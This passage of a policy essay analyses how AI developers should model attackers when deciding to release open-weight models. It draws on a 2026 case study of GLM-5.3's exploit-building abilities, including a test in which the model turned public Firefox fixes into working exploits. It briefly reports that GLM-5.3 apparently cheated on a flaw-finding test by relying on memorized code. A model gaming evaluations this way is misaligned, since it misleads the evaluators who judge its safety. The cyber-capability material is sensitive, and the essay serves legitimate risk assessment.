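Schneier (2010) makes this objection to security policy in general in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*. He argues that people who plan for the worst case consider only half of the costs and benefits, and replace probabilities with "possibilistic thinking", in which anything imaginable becomes a reason to act. Almost any technology, including ones that protect people, would fail such a test.

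#### Will attackers use what they could use?

Attackers won't necessarily use a model just because it can help with an attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that risk depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do, and that a benchmark at best gives partial information about how often they happen. They expect attackers to adopt an AI tool if it saves money, lets them reach more victims, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection.

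The main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though language models can write convincing emails and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. An industry group saw attacks rise until March 2023 and then drop suddenly, and it attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away free internet addresses. The difficulty of writing emails was apparently not what limited phishing.

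Lukošiūtė and Swanda also describe adversarial examples, which are images with small, calculated changes that make an AI system misidentify them. Researchers studied this threat for a decade but saw little of it in practice. More than 7,700 papers on the problem cite the 2013 paper that introduced it, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using the technique to harm a working system. Attackers who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, such as wearing a mask.

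Profit explains much of the gap between possible and actual attacks. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) observes that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally give an attacker access to a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost more than the information is worth. Herley adds that criminals who target the general public have limited gains and real costs, so they need methods that work on a large scale. A developer worried about such criminals can reasonably ignore an attack that costs $5 million and earns $50,000.

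The argument from profit is much weaker for terrorists and states, which may accept a financial loss to achieve a political aim. The evidence on slow adoption is also out of date. The phishing figures end in 2023, and by September 2026 Anthropic had described criminals, a state operation and a lone activist using AI agents for most of the work in real attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves allowed for gradual adoption. Low use in a model's first year is therefore weak evidence about use in its third year, when the developer of an open-weight model can no longer undo the release.

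### Marginal risk and the sum of small steps

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. For example, an open model that repeats information from Wikipedia about a virus adds little risk, even if its answer looks alarming by itself. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made the concept central to the debate about open weights.

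They ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to work through six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against it.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

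One paper checked seven earlier studies and found six of them incomplete. Its own preliminary analysis found a low marginal risk from using open models to find software flaws, because good tools for this already existed and defenders could use them too. It found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier to produce and there was no good defence.

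The low estimate for software flaws was based on the assumption that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools. It dates from early 2024 and needs revising because criminals have since used a model to find a previously unknown flaw, although that model may not have been open. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and covers only known threats.

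#### Which baseline?

The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline it is measured against. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing the increase in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. It also raises the question of whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and whose. If each company includes the systems it expects its competitors to release, every company can justify a reckless release by pointing to the others.

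Developers have not agreed on an answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they use different baselines, which can shift over time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework for letting the company justify a deployment by how little risk it adds relative to competitors.

A shifting baseline can hide a large total increase. Suppose a rule lets developers release any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than three percentage points over the best model already available. If that best model gives a 10% chance and each new release adds two points, the chance reaches 30% after ten releases without anyone breaking the rule. In their paper on gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, but they also warn that a series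 of open releases could reach high or even critical levels of danger without any single large increase. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects comparisons between a developer's new open model and its previous one as a "slippery slope". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends first setting a stable level of tolerable risk. A fixed baseline would also help. Anthropic's policy, for instance, compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. In the example, a limit of three points above a fixed baseline would stop the second release, which would bring the total increase to four points.

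But a fixed baseline can lead a developer to withhold a model for no benefit, since releasing it may change very little if an equally dangerous model is already available for download. Marginal risk measures what one developer's decision would change. No developer alone can control absolute risk, which is how dangerous the situation has become overall, so limiting it requires agreement among developers or a regulator who applies the limit to all of them.

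### Two decision rules

People who agree on all the test results can still disagree about the release, because they apply different rules. A developer who wants to limit the worst outcome releases the model only if:

max T(M, a), over all plausible attackers a, is below the threshold

A developer who wants to minimise expected harm, while counting the benefits, releases it only if:

Sum over attackers of attempts × (T − B) × damage per success is less than the benefit

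As before, T is the success rate with the model and B the rate without it. The benefit includes whatever the model does for defenders. Suppose the three attackers in the example have these figures:

| Attacker's budget | Attempts per year | Success rate without and with the model | Damage per success | Expected added damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 1%, 2% | $10 million | $2 million |
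| $100,000 | 2 | 6%, 10% | $100 million | $8 million |
| $5 million | 0.01 | 40%, 45% | $1 trillion | $500 million |

If the model brings $1 billion a year in benefits, the second rule allows the release, because the expected added damage is $510 million. The first rule forbids it, because 45% is above the 30% threshold. But withholding the model would not bring the danger below 30%, because the richest attacker is above that threshold even without it.

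The second rule gives a different answer if the richest attacker is slightly more likely to act. With 0.03 attempts a year instead of 0.01, the expected damage rises to about $1.5 billion and the developer should withhold the model. Nobody can reliably tell whether to expect one attempt in 100 years or three. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, relying heavily on how often similar events have happened, and then adds the models' effect. This works well for common crimes, but there are few past cases for estimating how often a trillion-dollar attack would happen.

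The first rule has this problem too. It doesn't use explicit probabilities, but someone still has to decide which attackers are plausible, and that is a rough judgement of probability. Wallace and colleagues, for example, left out attackers who could train their own model. A developer who included such attackers might never release anything.

Assuming the worst case is not always the stricter choice, either. A model might raise no attacker's success rate above 20%, but add two percentage points to the chance that each of 100,000 attempted frauds succeeds. If a successful fraud costs $1 million, the model adds $2 billion in expected damage. The first rule allows this release and the second forbids it, because a limit on the most successful attacker doesn't depend on how many attackers there are.

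The two rules lead to the same decision when even the strongest plausible attacker stays well below the threshold and few people would try, and when ordinary attackers could already use the model to do enormous damage. They lead to different decisions when only a rare attacker crosses the threshold, when that attacker hardly needs the model, or when small harms are very common. A developer should therefore state which rule it uses as well as which attacker it assumes. Outsiders would currently struggle to check either rule, because *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company it assessed below 25% on defining how much risk it tolerates in terms that others can verify.

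A release that can't be undone calls for more caution under the second rule too. Suppose the developer thinks that 0.01 and 0.03 attempts a year are equally likely. Releasing the model now would bring a net gain of $490 million a year in the first case and a net loss of $510 million in the second, for an average loss of $10 million. If waiting would reveal which is true, the developer could release the model only in the first case, for an average gain of $245 million a year. Waiting helps only if the developer learns something in the meantime, so a delay needs a plan for reducing the uncertainty.

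### Proposals between the extremes

#### A bounded attacker

Testers can assume a strong attacker with fixed limits, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. *FUSE* (2026), a method for testing dangerous abilities, sets much tighter limits. Its attacker has a general scientific education and can send repeated questions through a commercial API, but has no expertise in the harmful field and no laboratory.

Limits on the assumed attacker make the test finite and let other people repeat it. They also show what the test leaves out. For instance, a good result against the *FUSE* attacker shows nothing about someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights. But limits can't show who will attack, and a developer can set them just below the point where the model becomes dangerous.

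#### Results for several attackers

An AI developer can report results for several attackers instead of choosing one. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers who can fine-tune a model on one machine, professional teams, and well-resourced groups comparable to an AI developer. A reader who disagrees with the AI developer about which attacker matters can then look at the result for a different one.

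Measuring success at several attack budgets need not cost much more than a single test. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) records how much a model spends on each hacking challenge and counts the challenge as solved at a given budget only if the model solved it within that budget. One run at a high budget therefore gives results for every smaller one. The success rate on these attacks rose steadily with spending, while the strongest models came close to their best results on a defensive task within about 20 tool uses. This suggests that extra money helped attackers more than defenders, although one set of tasks for each side can't establish a general pattern. The method also doesn't cover fine-tuning or human skill, which would need separate tests.

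Results for weaker attackers can be misleading once the weights are public, because ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has modified. The largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify, so some of the gap between the groups may remain for now. But a developer can't treat the results for the four attackers as separate risks. It also needs a rule for what to do when three results are below the threshold and one is above it.

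#### A safety margin

A developer can base its tests on the attacker it expects and then leave room for error. Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise its use. xAI's framework also mentions a "margin of security" in deciding which risks are acceptable, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks.

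A margin allows for methods that the testers missed, but its size is hard to justify. Suppose the developer in the example expected an attacker with $100,000 and halved its threshold to 15%. The model would still pass, because it scores 10% at that budget, even though it reaches 45% at $5 million. A margin on the score works only if the developer knows how quickly the score rises with spending.

The developer could instead multiply the attacker's budget to allow for falling costs. To cover three years at the threefold rate, it would need to test with 27 times the expected budget, or $2.7 million for an attacker who has $100,000. At the tenfold rate, it would need 1,000 times the budget, or $100 million. That is more than GPT-4 cost to train, according to RAND's 2024 report, and hardly any developer would spend it on testing one model. A larger budget can therefore cover a year or two of rapid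 change, but probably not the whole period in which people might use the weights.

#### An expiry date

A finding that a model is safe could expire after six months, or whenever something important changes. Tse and colleagues call for new tests after a material change in a model's training, design, tools or form of release. Expiry would stop a developer from relying on an old result after better methods of adaptation appear. It suits closed models well, because the developer can add protections if the new result is worse.

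A worse result found after an open-weight model is released comes too late to change the release, but it might still warn defenders, lead websites to stop hosting the model, or change the decision about the next one. Open-weight models therefore need a safety margin before release, while decisions about closed models can rely mainly on expiry dates.

Releasing a model in stages can delay the irreversible step of publishing its weights. Tse and colleagues suggest first giving the model to approved researchers or offering it through an API, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. The developer can then learn how people use the model while there is still time to respond. But a trial period without incident is only moderately reassuring, because the most dangerous attackers may wait for the weights.

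### Naming the attacker before the test

None of these proposals prevents a developer from choosing a convenient attacker after seeing the results. Suppose a developer promises to test against "a crime syndicate", which on RAND's scale can have up to $1 million. At $100,000, the model in the example scores 10% and passes. If the score rises by equal steps each time the budget doubles, the model scores about 31% at $1 million and fails. Both budgets fit the description, so a developer who saw both results could publish only the first and truthfully say it had kept its promise.

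Medical researchers face a similar problem. A trial that measures twenty outcomes may find one improvement by chance, and readers can't judge that result if the researchers leave out the other nineteen. Many researchers therefore commit beforehand to which outcomes they will report, and Zhang wants AI developers to also commit beforehand to the attacker's six attributes.

He suggests a public registry, modelled on the one economists use for their trials, that would record the date of each profile before anyone knew the results. An outside auditor would check that the developer's policy covers all six attributes, and then check for every new model that the tests matched the profile. A developer who is unsure about an attribute could register a range, such as any period up to a month. For a range of budgets, the developer should also register which figure will decide the outcome, because otherwise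 they could pick the most convenient one later.

The dated record matters because developers' policies change. *Silent Revision* compares earlier and later wordings to find changes that developers did not disclose. In one framework, a threshold for automated AI research used to cover a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, but the later version covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. A similar change to the description of an attacker could turn a failed test into a pass, and a dated record would let outsiders notice the change.

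A shared set of attributes would also make results easier to compare. Zhang cites a study of six agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social record. Correlations between their ratings ranged from only 0.38 to 0.71, and differences in which attributes they considered explained 38% of the disagreement. Two AI developers who both report a "low marginal risk" may likewise be assuming different attackers, and readers can't tell that from the phrase alone.

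#### What registration can't prevent

A developer could still register a weak attacker, and it may know from tests on its previous model, or on an early version of the new one, which attacker is likely to give a favorable result. To prevent this, developers would have to register attacker profiles before testing any version of a model for dangerous abilities, and preferably let an outside body choose at least one attacker. Somebody also has to be able to act when critics spot a bad choice.

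Zhang argues that organisations can use the same framework even if they worry about different threats, because they need to share only the vocabulary, not the choice of attacker. If useful new methods appear after registration, the developer could add them in a dated amendment and report results with and without them, as long as the amendment never replaces the original plan.

Cost is a stronger objection. A trial with novices like Active Site's cost $1.9 million, so running one for each of three attackers would cost about $5.7 million without savings from combining them. Small developers could not afford this for every release, and audits might delay even large developers. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing only for models that exceed the best closed models, and would accept simpler tests for models well below that level. That would reduce the burden, but someone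 would first have to establish how capable each model is after adaptation.

Detailed profiles and results could also help attackers. If a developer published that a team of five with $200,000 succeeded after switching to a particular kind of training data, similar teams would learn that the project is feasible and how to begin. To limit this risk, Wallace and colleagues described their methods only in general terms and kept the modified weights private. They judged that the benefits of publishing outweighed what attackers could learn. Zhang would leave sensitive details out of the public registry.

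Developers can usually publish the assumed attacker's budget, time and general level of skill before the test without much danger, because these reveal much less than the methods that worked. If a developer withholds the detailed results, which are more sensitive, outsiders can't check whether it tested against the attacker it named, so an auditor with full access would have to check instead.

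## What did the release of GLM-5.3 show about each side's predictions?

Events in 2026 partly tested the worst-case and realistic views. Anthropic built a model and restricted who could use it because it was so good at hacking. Less than five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai let anyone download a model with some of the same abilities. Some people had warned of a disaster if criminals got such a model, while others expected trouble that society could cope with.

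### From a restricted model to a public one

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it only to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing. An attacker who finds a flaw in a program still needs an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at building exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for the limited release.

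*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. These engineers lacked the expertise that such work used to require, although people who work at an AI company aren't typical novices.

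Carlini and colleagues expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a transition that might be "tumultuous". Anthropic restricted the model to give defenders a head start. Defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic.

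Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measure how well a model builds exploits. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

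Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. The company had trained the model to find security flaws. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested safety controls and gave selected security partners access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release. The weights were public by the end of August.

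Two weeks is enough time to test a model and warn a few partners, but not to repair much of the world's software. The almost five months between Anthropic's announcement and Z.ai's release gave defenders far more time.

The model's size limits who can run it privately. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory for the weights, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most individuals would have to rent hardware or pay a company that hosts the model, and that company could in principle notice an attack.

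### How far behind was GLM-5.3?

Defenders have as long to prepare as an open model takes to match a closed one. In July, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this lag for the models then available. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks. One network had about 20 computers and involved a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours.

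The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the same open model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines the results of several hacking benchmarks. For GLM-5.3, Epoch AI used its index of hacking tests, with results in Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview. The estimates are:

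| Source | Open model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
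| Fasano and colleagues, exploit building | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4–5 months, from the release dates |

For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. In July, it cautioned that the shorter lag did not show whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview's sudden jump.

Within weeks, GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview at building exploits. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives Anthropic's figures as 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily produce that difference. Fasano and colleagues also found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak.

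Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has an interest in making open releases look dangerous, but it also has an interest in making its own model look hard to match. Other results broadly support the comparison. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how much control over the program the model gains. CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's set-up may be slightly more generous, since Z.ai reported 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and CAISI measured 21.4%.

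Japan's AI safety institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and, as Fasano and colleagues note, judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Epoch AI's longer lag is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's comparison, because six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. One likely reason is that GLM-5.3 is weaker at longer operations than at single exploits. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three of 13 multistage attacks at least once in a test by the security company Irregular, so its average success rate across the scenarios was at most 23%. Epoch AI gives 29.2% for Mythos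 Preview on the same benchmark, though the scenarios may have changed between the two tests. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) also describes GLM-5.3 as trailing the leading models, though it was the best open model Irregular had tested.

AISI had found the same pattern in GLM-5.2, with a lag of four months on short tasks and almost seven in simulated networks. The lag therefore depends on the attacker. A skilled group that needs only an exploit can get nearly as much from the open model as from a closed one a few months older, while someone who needs the model to run the whole attack has to wait longer for a comparable open model.

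These lags are also for an attacker who uses the model with little modification. AISI made no special effort to adapt the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker who fine-tunes the weights or builds better agent software might have a shorter lag. On the other hand, AISI's networks had no active defenders, who would make a real attack harder.

Some test scores are weak evidence of whether a model can carry out new attacks. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, and that Claude Mythos 5, Mythos Preview's successor, scored 83.8%. Epoch AI had already suspected in June that the best models were near the maximum on this test. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code memorized from training, which may have helped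 it spot what had changed.

The gap between the models is larger in Z.ai's results for exploits. Baptista and Chen report the announcement's figures for a timed test of building attacks. After two hours, GLM-5.3 had finished 105 tasks and Mythos 5 had finished 181. After six hours, the totals were 130 and 247. Tripling the time raised GLM-5.3's total by 24% and Mythos 5's by 36%, so the extra time did not close the gap.

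A reassuring result about another open model was soon out of date. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 did not reach ExploitBench's most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this result as a sign that alarm about open models may be excessive. But in Z.ai's tests a month later, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%.

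### Attacks on Firefox for $1,000

When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, it publishes the corrected code before users receive the new version. An attacker who recognises what the correction is for can use the flaw against people who don't have the update yet. This used to take considerable time and expertise, or access to a restricted model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could do this on its own.

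The model received a version of Firefox, some simple tools and only information public on the day that version came out. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the researchers told the model to look for fixes that had not reached users, then gave it no further help. The model's goal was to create a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

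GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12 hours. The model's training data is unlikely to have included the answers, because Z.ai released the weights weeks before the first of these versions. This makes the experiment better evidence about new attacks than most benchmark scores.

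For the most recent versions, the model also had to find a second, unpublished flaw, which it did in every attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attacks should now be harder, so the $1,000 figure may not hold for later versions.

#### The budget and skill it takes

RAND's scale allows an amateur several days and up to $1,000. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment, but only about $6,000 of that went on the six successes. The first attacker to try the method would have to pay for some of the preparation, though probably not all of it. An attacker who got a working set-up from somebody else would pay little more than $1,000. A newcomer's budget would therefore fall between an amateur's and a criminal syndicate's.

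Mozilla now updates Firefox every week, so an attacker who wanted an exploit for every version would spend about $52,000 a year at the same price per exploit. A professional with $10,000, the limit of RAND's second tier, could pay for ten weeks of exploits. But a single exploit can work on every visitor who has the version it targets, so the cost per victim may be tiny.

Ament and colleagues designed the set-up to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, and the model did the specialist work of building the exploit. This is good evidence that an attacker no longer needs to know how to attack a browser. It is weaker evidence that a complete beginner could do the same, because the people who prepared the experiment knew what a working set-up needed.

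#### What the experiment left out

The researchers attacked their own copies of Firefox, but a criminal would have to attract people to the page with the exploit, keep the page online and avoid security software. Stolen passwords are worth nothing until the criminal gets into an account that contains something valuable. A group that already runs fraudulent websites has solved most of these problems, so it would gain more from GLM-5.3 than a novice who has only the exploit.

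Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. The difference between the browsers does show that an attack's success depends heavily on the target. A $1,000 test would have revealed the danger from a criminal who didn't care which of Firefox's 200 million users they attacked, so a developer would not have needed to assume a state's budget.

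### The predictions

Most of the warnings in April were vague about how much damage to expect. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it wrote that similar abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, predicted "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi expected "chaos", with attackers able to exploit previously unknown flaws in almost all software.

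On 28 April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) made the more specific forecast that attacks through known but unpatched flaws would probably increase over the following months. In August, after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

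Other writers thought that restricting one model would change little. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argued in July that criminals would benefit most from models they could run privately, because these could help with many stages of an attack. Lawfare called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to focus on securing their systems. Both took the danger seriously but disagreed with Anthropic about what could still be done.

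#### Lambert's argument

The clearest challenge to the warnings came from Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects. On 6 October, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April. He thought security incidents would have clearly increased, but as an acceleration of an existing trend. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which by his account had crossed the same threshold of ability as Mythos. He said that anyone had been able to download it for over a month and that little had visibly changed.

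Lambert (2026) partly reconsidered on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a wave of newly disclosed flaws that people had begun to call "Black October". He still largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it. He admits he should have defined "fine" and doubts it is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies handle software. He also gives more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting a catastrophe.

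His revised position is close to what Carlini and colleagues had written in April. Both expect a difficult transition that defenders eventually get through. They still disagree about how much damage attackers will do during that transition, and neither side had given a numerical estimate.

Lambert also thinks open models provide some balance between attackers and defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after leading American models refused to help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI replies that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos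 on speed, because the model needed at most two days to use a fix that had not yet reached users. The experiment doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about that.

### Disclosures, attacks and GLM-5.3's part in them

The events of the autumn are easy to run together, but they are evidence of different things:

| Event | What it establishes | Link to GLM-5.3 |
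|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of critical flaws, including PHP2Shell and one in GitLab | Somebody found the flaws, perhaps a defender | Unknown |
| Suspected theft of billions in cryptocurrency from Binance, late October | Attackers probably broke in | Unknown |
| Automated attack on Taiwan's government with open-source AI agents, reported in August | Attackers already used freely available AI tools | Researchers reported it before the weights were public |
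| Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox | The model can build working exploits | Certain, but no real victims |

A rise in disclosed flaws can mean that security is improving rather than that attacks are increasing, because companies often disclose a flaw when a defender has found it and they have a fix. The rise also began long before GLM-5.3. Epoch AI found that serious disclosed flaws across 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Glasswing gave defenders up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so some of the increase probably came from a better-funded search rather than a better model. Z.ai reported in August that its own models had found more than 2,400 flaws.

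But disclosures can lead to attacks, because each public fix gives attackers something to study. The Firefox experiment showed how cheaply this can be done with an open model. KIberblick describes an August case in which somebody scanned a proposed security fix for OCaml software ten minutes after it became public. The wave of disclosures may therefore have helped companies that update quickly but endangered users of products that are slow to receive updates. The researchers worry most about phones and internet routers, where an update can take weeks or months.

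The theft from Binance is not evidence that an AI model was involved. As Lambert points out, hackers were stealing large sums from cryptocurrency companies well before 2026, so such a theft is a poor measure of what changed. Reports that security teams were overworked are also ambiguous, because defenders would be busy whether they were stopping thieves or repairing flaws that no criminal had used.

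According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 as of 6 October. This is limited evidence of safety, because developers can't monitor a model that attackers run themselves. Suppose attackers had used GLM-5.3 in 100 serious attacks, and investigators could identify the model in 2% of such cases. The chance that they had identified it in none would be 13%. With 20 attacks, it would be 67%. At that rate, the lack of attributions is evidence against hundreds of serious attacks, but it can't rule out a few dozen.

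### What can the first two months settle?

Anthropic was right that comparable hacking abilities would spread soon. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in less than five months, and its developer had no agreement with Anthropic to protect the model in the same way.

The damage is harder to judge, because GLM-5.3 came out under different conditions from those Lambert asked about. By late August, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months. When Anthropic announced it in April, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired. If the weights had been public then, attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time as defenders. The calm in September therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic's caution was unnecessary or prevented a disaster. The caution may be part of the reason for the calm, but attackers might have been just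 as slow in April.

GLM-5.3 is also somewhat weaker than the model in Lambert's argument, at least over long operations. A disaster caused by GLM-5.3 would have been strong evidence against his argument, but the absence of one is weaker evidence for it, especially as applied to an unrestricted Mythos Preview.

Two months without a disaster should still change some people's minds. If one forecaster expected a 50% chance of disaster in each month after the release and another expected 1%, two uneventful months had a probability of 25% on the first view and 98% on the second. Someone who had thought both views equally plausible should now give the first a probability of about 20%. The same two months barely help to distinguish a 1% monthly risk from no risk, although a 1% monthly risk adds up to an 11% chance of disaster within a year.

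Some attackers would also need longer than that. A group has to notice the model, build software around it and choose its victims. Spies may deliberately stay hidden for years. Epoch AI published its Firefox results at the end of October and Lambert wrote his reconsideration the same week, so criminals who learned from the results would have had little time to act before he wrote.

Later months will be harder to interpret. In late October, Ament and colleagues expected the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro to be released in early November and thought it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of hacking. If attacks increase after that, investigators may be unable to tell which model contributed, so even a clear increase would be weak evidence of what GLM-5.3 alone added.

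The release provides almost no evidence about biological risk. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, and none of the comparisons with Mythos Preview measured whether GLM-5.3 helps people in a laboratory. Many hackers are active at any time and can try a new exploit within hours, so a dangerous new hacking tool has a fair chance of leaving some trace within months. An attempt at a biological weapon could take a year or more, and very few people would try, so one would expect two uneventful months even if a model had greatly increased that risk.
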